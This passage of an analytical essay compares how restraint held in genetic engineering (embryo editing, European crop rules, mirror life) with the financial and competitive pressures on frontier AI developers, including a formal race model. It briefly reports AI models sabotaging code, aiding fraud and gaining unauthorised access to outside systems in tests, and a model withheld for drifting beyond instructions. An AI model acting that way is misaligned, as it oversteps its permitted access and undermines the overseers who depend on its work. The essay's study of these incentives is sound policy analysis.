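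NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's laboratory in New York. Couples from families with severe inherited diseases have donated embryos to the company. Its scientists extract stem cells from the embryos and test whether editing tools can correct the faulty genes. Tie argues that hundreds of millions of people have diseases that such tools might prevent in the next generation. But most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing would mainly help those who produce few or no unaffected embryos. The market for enhancement could be much larger, if it worked and the law allowed it.

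The American ban applies to starting a pregnancy, so a private company can do most of the earlier work legally. This lets researchers find many of a tool's faults before anybody uses it to make a child. But by the time the technique is ready, investors may have spent a great deal of money and have a strong interest in changing the law.

In 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They may have been protecting their own field as well as future children. Their members treat existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt them much as Gelsinger's death did. So part of the industry has a commercial reason to want another part to wait. But a fixed-length moratorium ends whether or not anyone has learned what they needed to know, and companies can spend the ten years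 preparing to start on the day it expires.

### Modified crops in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified crops are the clearest example of governments restraining an industry that wanted to sell. In 1986 the US government decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests could cover genetically engineered products, and that regulators should look at the product more than the method. American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerate a weedkiller in 1996. Within about twenty years, such varieties covered more than 90% of the country's soybean fields.

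From 1990, European law applied special rules to plants based on the method used to make them. A plant that counted as a genetically modified organism needed its own risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone could grow or sell it. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union (EU) approved no new modified crops, and since then European farmers have grown only one, an insect-resistant maize, on any significant scale. Europe has still imported large quantities of modified soybeans for animal feed, so it restricted the farming of modified crops much more than their consumption.

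The timing helps explain the difference. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Genetically modified soybeans reached European ports that autumn. Environmental groups campaigned against them, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. The first modified crops also did little for shoppers, because farmers and seed companies got most of the gains. Europeans therefore gave up almost nothing by refusing modified food, unlike an American drug company, which would have lost its lead by delaying human insulin.

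Critics usually say Europe was cautious without evidence of harm. In 2010 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years. It concluded that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no good evidence that modified foods were less safe to eat than others. EU law also treated similar risks differently. It exempted older varieties that breeders had created with radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations. But in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants with small, precise edits did not qualify for this exemption.

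The charge is largely right about food but weaker about farming, because the American committee also found that heavy use of one weedkiller on tolerant crops had produced resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers. But a tolerant crop from conventional breeding could cause the same problem, so the finding supports regulating a plant's traits more than regulating the method used to create it.

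Europe's strict rules were much easier to justify in the first few years after 1998 than in the next twenty. Their defenders can point out that nobody had 25 years of evidence in 1998, and that starting with strict rules is sensible when a mistake may spread by seed and pollen. But NIH relaxed its own strict rules within three years, while Europe kept its rules long after the evidence had become reassuring. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

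On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted to loosen the rules for plants bred with new genomic techniques, which include gene editing. The vote was 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The new law divides these plants into two categories.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | A limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also produce | More extensive or complex changes |
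| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies, then treat it like a conventional one | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for other modified crops |
| Labels | On seed and other breeding material | Full labelling and traceability |
| National bans on growing | No special right | Allowed, even after EU approval |

The new EU law on genomic plants excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides from its more lightly regulated category (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*). The rules will not apply before mid-2028.

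Scientific evidence and economic interest both contributed to the change. There is little scientific reason to regulate a plant more strictly if a breeder could have obtained it by crossing. But WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) reports that Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the Parliament, also called it a choice for "innovation, competitiveness, and food security". Some of these plants are already on sale or in advanced development in other countries, so European breeders could see that they were falling behind.

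Among the opponents, organic farming groups still won labels on seed and a ban on the new techniques in organic production, but not the limits they wanted on patents. They have principles at stake and also a market to protect, since organic farmers can charge more partly because their food is free of modified crops. Organic farmers therefore gained from European caution every year, whereas no group of American biologists or companies gained in this way from the 1976 guidelines. That probably helped European caution last, and would have done so whether or not the crops were dangerous.

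### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Nobody has made such an organism, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA.

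In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, and most existing antibiotics would probably not work. It would find fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria do, but it could live on those whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The researchers thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

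Before the warning, scientists had a reason to try to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would be "a second tree of life". Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells and use them safely. Chinese and European funders supported related work. A group writing in *Science* had warned in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but this apparently had little effect on these grants.

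Serious study of the risk began with people who were not trying to build mirror cells. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on threats such as pandemics, began to fund Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That research included mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a US genetics research centre, points out that some of the scientists who signed the warning had hoped to make mirror bacteria. They gave up a chance to be first, as the signers of the Berg letter had done temporarily, but the halt they asked for had no expected end.

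The researchers did give something up, but not much. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* reports that they could think of no beneficial use for the bacteria. The useful products are single mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. A company can make such drugs chemically, without a living mirror cell, much as Genentech could make insulin without natural human DNA.

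Some useful tools are also steps towards a mirror organism. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, and a mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs more cheaply. It would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists think nobody should make mirror ribosomes. Others want to allow them for making drugs outside cells. The profit motive is therefore weak for the last step, but not for every earlier step.

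Since the warning, several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Scientists at a 2025 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement against creating it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but no binding international ban exists. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. In a footnote, the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 includes creating a mirror organism among the experiments that federal money cannot support. According to another footnote, stopping all such work would require new legislation.

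Not everyone is convinced that the danger is so large. At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published, individual speakers said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism and that it was too early to choose measures against it. Ireland reports that the evidence on immune systems is less certain than that on antibiotics. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants laboratories to test whether immune cells detect mirror molecules. These tests would not require a mirror organism or bring anyone much closer to making one, which avoids part of the problem that troubled the biologists at Asilomar. But nobody can fully test how a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild without creating one.

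### What makes restraint last

No condition was present in all four cases. The 1974 moratorium is a useful comparison because it had two of the conditions, and NIH soon relaxed the rules that followed it.

| | Body able to refuse | Visible victim | Organised opponents | Weak early profit | Agreement among the few able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No | Few | Yes | Yes |
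| Gene therapy after 1999 | Yes | Yes | Few | No | No |
| Embryo editing | Yes, in many countries | No confirmed injury | Yes | Until recently | Partly |
| Modified crops in Europe | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mirror life | Funders only | No | The researchers themselves | Yes | Yes |

Somebody held back in each of these cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often restraint occurs. They do suggest which of the conditions that favor restraint are temporary. Mirror life today most resembles recombinant DNA in 1974. A few laboratories could attempt the work, they have agreed not to, and nobody expects to make much money from it soon. With recombinant DNA, the small number of capable laboratories and the weak commercial incentive lasted only a few years, until the technique spread and companies entered the field.

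A simple calculation shows why the number of laboratories matters. Suppose each laboratory able to do the work has a probability *q* of breaking the agreement in any year, independently of the others. With *n* laboratories, the chance that the agreement survives *T* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*nT*)

If *q* is 1% and there are three laboratories, the agreement has about a 55% chance of lasting 20 years. With thirty laboratories, the chance is about 0.2%. With three laboratories and a *q* of 5%, raised by the prospect of profit, the chance is also about 5%. These numbers are invented, and real laboratories influence one another, but an agreement among colleagues is much less likely to last if either the number of laboratories or the temptation grows. Both may grow for mirror life. BBC Science Focus quotes a warning from the United Nations' scientific advisers in March 2026 that continued progress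 could make mirror life cheaper to create and accessible to more people. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create it.

A licensing body copes better with a growing number of developers, because it can require every newcomer to ask permission. It also copes better with the profit motive, since a company that wants to sell openly in a country cannot easily ignore that country's law. That is why European crop rules survived for decades even though large seed companies opposed them. But licensing does little to stop someone who works in secret or abroad, as He Jiankui's case shows, and the licensing body can itself come under pressure to approve applications.

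A single breach matters much more in some fields than in others. He Jiankui broke the rule on embryo editing, a court punished him, and most scientists still supported the rule. The consequences, however serious for the girls, were limited to them and any descendants. A mirror bacterium, if created even once, might spread beyond anyone's control. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore argue that rules which adapt as problems appear would give little protection. They want the United States to seek an agreement with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects another country of trying.

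We can judge how durable restraint is only by seeing what happens when the incentive to abandon it grows. Gene therapy sped up as better treatments and investors arrived, but developers still needed the FDA's permission. Europe has kept its strict rules for most modified crops through nearly thirty years of commercial pressure, and the European Parliament relaxed them only for plants that breeding could also produce. The bans on embryo editing are facing their first real test now, because for most of the period since 2018 hardly any doctor thought the technique was ready. Restraint on mirror life has not faced such a test.

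The same improvement can make a technique both safer and easier to sell, so the end of restraint does not prove that commercial interests overrode safety concerns. Base editing may be an example. If Congress lifted the American ban on heritable editing, supporters could point to fewer unintended changes, critics could point to the start-ups with a commercial interest in the decision, and both arguments would be plausible. It would help to know whether regulators had set the safety standard before the companies needed approval, and whether they had ever refused an applicant.

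Long-lasting restraint may also be a mistake. Of the four cases, Europe kept its crop rules longest against commercial pressure, despite very weak evidence that modified food was harmful. The warning about mirror life concerns a far greater danger, but its signers have no power to enforce it. How long restraint lasts therefore seems to depend more on who can refuse permission, and who benefits from refusal, than on the size of the hazard. Kalra and colleagues advise starting early on laws and treaties because these take a long time. A ban on mirror organisms would also be easier to pass now, since no company yet has a product that depends on making them.

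## Careers, money and knowledge in AI development

Artificial intelligence already earns its developers a great deal of money, unlike mirror life. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, sell access to those models, and many of their staff own shares whose value depends on the next model. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its rival Anthropic makes the Claude models and published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

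### What staff gain from speed

An engineer at a frontier developer who loses a race can lose some credit, as a biologist does, but the company's share price may matter more to her.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, its staff held about $232 billion in equity, or roughly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings varied widely. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million, counting only shares they already fully owned. Both firms relied on models because Anthropic did not disclose individual holdings.

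With holdings this large, a small change in the share price can change an employee's wealth by more than a year's salary. If a delay lowered the price by 1%, the average employee would be $440,000 poorer on paper. By comparison, in May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus equity. The few employees who can decide when a model comes out usually own shares, and so do the colleagues who might object.

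Shares also give staff a reason to prevent accidents, since investors pay less for a company that they expect to lose customers or lawsuits. This reason is weaker when nobody can trace the harm to the company, or when the harm would cost more than the company could pay. Anthropic acknowledged the second problem when it warned investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). This supports P2, the premise that developers bear only part of the harm.

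An employee who resigns over safety may give up a lot of money. Many employees hold options to buy shares at an old, low price, but they normally have to stay for some time before the options become theirs. At the end of September, holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion was already available to them. The other $46 billion comes to almost $9 million per employee. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said that very few people had left and that staff understood what they would be giving up. Employees may also stay because they like the work or think the company is careful. But the share sale could make dissent easier, because an employee who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign.

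Some people have left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees already owned. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety research, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Experienced safety researchers are scarce enough that they can resign without ending their careers, though their next job may be at another company also competing to develop AI.

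Employers therefore have some reason to keep such people happy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that many of its staff joined because of its safety mission and might leave if they came to think the company was not living up to its values.

Giving the money away may not remove the incentive. Anthropic adds three shares to each one that its longer-serving staff pledge to charity, up to half of the shares they fully own, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The charity therefore gets four shares for each one pledged, so an employee who cares about it may want the price to rise even more than before.

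### Races to announce and to launch

Being first to report a scientific result still matters in AI. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders checked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers and announced its result two days before Google. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the organisers had asked AI developers to. Since the two models got the same score, OpenAI gained only publicity by going first, and the only drawback of its haste was weaker verification.

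Companies also race to launch products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day before it set a price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that a billing error at first undercharged most users. The dates suggest that the companies were watching each other, but neither the dates nor the billing error shows that either company skipped a safety test.

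### How much money depends on the next model

A run rate, or annualised revenue, is a company's sales over a recent short period projected over a year. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* explains that this figure can be far from what the company goes on to earn. OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate it in different ways.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
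|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion (finance chief) | |
| May 2026 | | Over $47 billion (company) |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion (unnamed sources) | |
| End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion (finance chief) | About $71 billion (company) |
| End of October 2026 | | About $81 billion (company) |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion (unnamed sources) | |

The figures from unnamed sources may be unreliable. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion, which was about $20 billion too high, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated the figure. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors had added 70% growth to a starting figure of $40 billion, using a method that suited Anthropic's accounts but not OpenAI's.

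Anthropic's growth is less open to doubt, because it had to report its revenue to regulators. Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.6 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and then to $17 billion in the third quarter. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had slowed by then and the company was again making an operating loss. The much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months is misleading, since $94 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

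OpenAI's autumn sales give a rough idea of how much revenue a company loses when it lacks a popular new model. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*, reports that sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September and then stopped growing. One unnamed source said that November sales were nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. This implies an annualized forecast of around $62 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month.

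The *Journal*'s sources mostly blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception. But that model came out in mid-November, so it can hardly explain why OpenAI had been struggling since the end of September. Around then, OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. OpenAI may therefore have lost part of the missing revenue by withholding Astra, although nobody has published an estimate.

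Both companies have also promised to spend money they do not yet earn. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, almost all for computing, with about $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The payments due by then average about $106 billion a year, well above its October run rate. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, fifteen times its annualised revenue. Either company could survive a pause of a few months, as OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and Anthropic had just raised most of the $81 billion from its share sale. A pause of a few years would be much harder to survive, because both companies made these commitments expecting rapid growth.

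The money also gives other companies a stake in the pace of development. Suppliers including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the share sale, and some will get money back when Anthropic buys their chips or rents their computers. Shares in Nvidia and Oracle fell when investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion, not $70 billion. Meta, which builds its own models, was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever. Far fewer powerful companies had a stake in how fast Genentech moved in 1980.

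Stricter checks on customers would also cost money. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is roughly $2 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months.

Anthropic's founders have some protection from investors who want more speed. The seven jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could slow down even if most other shareholders objected. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each can sell or give away 98% of the stock he or she held at the time of the sale and keep a say in how to use that share. They have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80%. The special share also lets them speed up when others object, so it reduces the pressure on them without providing supervision.

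### What the scientific results justify

Anthropic told investors that it hoped to "open new frontiers of discovery, and bring forth an age of miracles". The case for developing AI quickly depends on how well other people have verified such discoveries and on whether the discoveries require the most capable general models.

AI has produced at least one very well-tested result in biology. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, the archive in which Hill and Stein found that races lowered quality. In a 2020 contest, independent judges compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of the predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

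But AlphaFold is a specialised system that cannot write software or break into a computer. Its success therefore supports building more tools like it, much as Genentech's success with a synthetic gene supported avoiding unknown human DNA. A predicted structure is also only an early step towards a medicine, which still needs years of trials on patients.

Mathematicians can check results much sooner than medical researchers can. An expert may take months to check an ordinary written proof, but if the proof is in a formal language, a computer can confirm that each step follows from the last. People then need to check only that the formal statement means what they intended. A developer can therefore, with luck, have a mathematical result confirmed within days, while a claim about curing a disease may stay unresolved for a decade. P3, the premise that developers can claim benefits while hazards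 are uncertain, describes medicine much better than mathematics.

Developers can also give selected users access to a model without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. If the benefit of a model is discoveries in biology, its developer can give biologists access first.

### Using AI to build AI

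Models now help build their successors. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. It also said that in the third quarter its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

These are a company's own figures in a document meant to sell shares, and more code does not necessarily mean faster research. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, doing it 45 times as fast would not quite double her overall speed, because she would still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish. If it took 90% of her time, she would be about eight times as fast. Much of the new code may also be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

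A laboratory that put off cloning a gene for six months was six months behind. An AI developer that puts off training a model for six months may fall further behind, because it also has to build the next model without the first one's help, even if that help would have been modest.

However, this applies much more to training a model than to selling it. A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it for research. The developer then loses revenue but little speed, and outsiders know less about what the model can do. A rule that covered only public launches would not apply while the developer was using the model internally to speed up its research.

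### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Anthropic has argued since its early years that safety research needs very capable models, because some dangers appear only in them and some safety methods work only with them. Evidence supports this. In controlled tests, Anthropic's own models have sabotaged code and helped with fraud. OpenAI had to build and test GPT-6.1 Astra to learn that the model had become worse at staying within its instructions.

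OpenAI's discovery can also count against the argument, because the fault was in GPT-6.1 itself and nobody would have needed to know about it if the model had not existed. As with the influenza experiments, the argument is strongest if somebody else would have created the hazard anyway. For example, a company that expects a rival to build a similar model next year has a reason to study one first.

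As with recombinant DNA, though, this argument supports only contained study of a model before anyone builds a stronger one. It does not support selling the model to millions of people, except to the extent that sales fund the research. Nor does it support several companies each building a model as fast as they can, when outside researchers could study one company's model.

### A model of the race

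Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out in 2013 how a race of this kind could go wrong even if every team understood the danger. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the rules are:

1. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins.
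3. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

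Suppose two fully hostile teams know each other's capability, which is 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its speed is 0.3, and the follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would then probably cause a disaster, but it would have almost a 20% chance of success, and it places no value on losing. So the leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, where its speed is 0.5 and the follower could not overtake it even with no precautions. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

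Less hostile teams take less risk. Call the lead *L* and the leader's safety *s*. To win, the follower has to cut its safety to just under *s* − *L*, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to cut its safety as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *L*, which is the same as *s* ≤ *L*/*e*

At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

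The paper then assigns each team's capability at random and calculates the average risk. The percentages below come from its formulas, with capability ranging from 0 to 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
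| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The effect can reverse when capability varies much more than safety does and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then don't need to take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

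Ignorance is safer because a team that does not know where it stands faces the same trade-off whatever its strength. Cutting safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is the hostility between teams. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when *s* = 1/(*en*), or at complete safety if 1/(*en*) is above 1. Two fully hostile teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, and two half-hostile teams choose complete safety.

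AI companies should not keep their progress secret. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. An outside supervisor could also do very little without knowing what the companies' models can do.

### How well the race model fits

The model does not depend on P2, because it assumes that every team suffers fully from a disaster. Even so, two hostile teams run a 67% risk on average. If teams bore only part of the harm, they would have even less reason to be careful. Making companies pay for accidents would therefore help, but it would not be enough if each company still saw a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster.

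The commercial race is much less hostile than the one the paper models. OpenAI came second in revenue in 2026 with sales of about $50 billion a year, so second place was still worth a lot. Companies also launch new models every few months, which gives a loser many chances to catch up, while the paper treats the race as a single contest with one winner. OpenAI even withheld GPT-6.1 while it was behind, whereas in the simplest version of the model, a team that is behind would take almost any risk rather than let the leader win.

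Enmity is probably higher between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians use the race with China as an argument against safety rules. For instance, OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". People who believe such warnings will accept more risk to avoid losing, whether or not the warnings are true.

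Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the race model, a shorter lead leaves the leader less room for precautions. Abiri draws the opposite lesson, that a country should not give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. Both can be right, because a small gap makes it tempting to cut precautions but also makes the reward for cutting them smaller than it looks. Abiri's conclusion would fail if AI sped up AI research so much that a short lead became permanent. That possibility is also the best reason to think that the single decisive race in the model could happen.

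### Whether customers reward caution

One counterargument is that carelessness is bad for business, because a developer can lose customers after an incident. Amodei has written that Anthropic shows "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had told a journalist in December 2025 that this was perhaps the most likely outcome.

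Amodei benefits if people believe him, and one company's success doesn't show that caution caused it. Anthropic's coding tools are a simpler explanation. In October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Its run rate rose by $10 billion that month, and it sold its shares for more than it had first planned to ask. Customers might have bought even more without the incidents, but any commercial harm was too small to notice.

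A bank will stop using a model that deletes its records, but it has less reason to care if the model harms a stranger, which is the kind of harm P2 is about. Even safety improvements that protect the customer can make a product less attractive. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that "there's a tradeoff" between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. Buyers notice when a model gives up, but they may never notice when it goes slightly beyond its instructions and finishes the job.

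Companies have nonetheless given up some money for safety. OpenAI lost the sales that GPT-6.1 would have brought. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a bad moment to sell shares to the public, citing safety. This is weaker evidence, because investors were becoming wary of AI companies and OpenAI might have waited anyway.

### What delay costs other people

The race model leaves out the people whom AI could help. In it, safety slows a team down but costs the public nothing, so complete safety is always best for society. Suppose instead that complete safety would delay the benefits long enough to lose a fraction *d* of their value, and that lesser precautions would lose proportionately less. Society can then expect

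*s*(1 − *ds*)

Complete safety is still best if *d* is below one half. If waiting would lose 80% of the value, the best safety level is about 0.63, which means society should accept a 37% risk of disaster.

This simple extension counts a disaster as no worse than never having the technology. If a disaster would instead harm people as much as success would help them, complete safety is best even when waiting loses nearly all the benefits. The argument from delay therefore holds only if waiting would lose much of the benefit and a disaster would be fairly mild. A delay of a few months would rarely lose half the value of a technology that people will use for decades, but a delay of a few years might if a rival country used the time to gain a permanent advantage.

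An average like this does not show that a few months matter a great deal to some people, such as a patient who dies just before a treatment arrives. How many such people there are depends on what is delaying the treatment. If a drug is waiting for space in a clinical trial, a better AI model will not make it available sooner. While a developer tests its next model, doctors and scientists can keep using the current one, so they lose only what the new model would have added.

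## How far the comparison with genetic engineering holds

The history of recombinant DNA can support two opposite conclusions about AI. One is that AI developers will move fast under light supervision, because their incentives resemble those of the biologists who worked on recombinant DNA. The other is that fears about AI will turn out to be exaggerated, as fears about recombinant DNA did.

The reassuring conclusion, that AI will also turn out to be fairly safe, is much weaker. Recombinant DNA was fairly safe because of facts about bacteria, such as K-12's poor survival in the gut, that have no bearing on software. Experts can overestimate a new danger, as they did with recombinant DNA, but the researchers who treated Jesse Gelsinger underestimated one.

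The worrying conclusion depends on incentives, which two very different fields can share. The reasoning is:

1. In genetics, the developers' incentives (P1 to P4) pushed them towards speed and light supervision.
2. When they slowed down, something identifiable had offset the incentives, such as a funder's conditions or the fear of legislation.
3. AI developers have similar or stronger incentives.
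4. Whatever offset the incentives in genetics is weaker in AI.

If so, AI will move faster than genetic engineering did, and with less supervision, unless something new holds it back. One earlier field cannot prove this, because AI may differ in a way nobody has thought to compare, but it suggests which causes to look for.

### Grace's study of Asilomar

In 2015 Katja Grace compared Asilomar with early efforts to make AI safe. She worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She wanted to know how similar the two efforts were, whether Asilomar had succeeded, and what people worried about AI could learn from it. She used histories, documents and interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church.

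She also asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which recommends charities, why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. She chose six features from his answers to compare with Asilomar. If Asilomar had shared them and still succeeded, AI safety work would look more promising.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is new | Partly, since germs and introduced species pose similar problems | More so |
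| Few eminent scientists are worried | No, many of them led the response | AI researchers rarely led it |
| The danger is complicated to predict | Yes | Yes |
| Precautions help only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Partly |
| People get little feedback on their precautions | Yes | Yes |
| People act 15 years or more in advance | No, the experiments were already possible | Mostly |

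Asilomar was therefore a poor test of whether people can prepare for a distant danger. Grace concluded that it probably averted no disaster, because the dangers hardly existed. But it made laboratories safer and plausibly prevented regulation. When MIRI released the report, it said nobody had independently checked these conclusions. Grace made at least one error, crediting Stanley Cohen of Stanford with a Nobel Prize that a different Stanley Cohen won.

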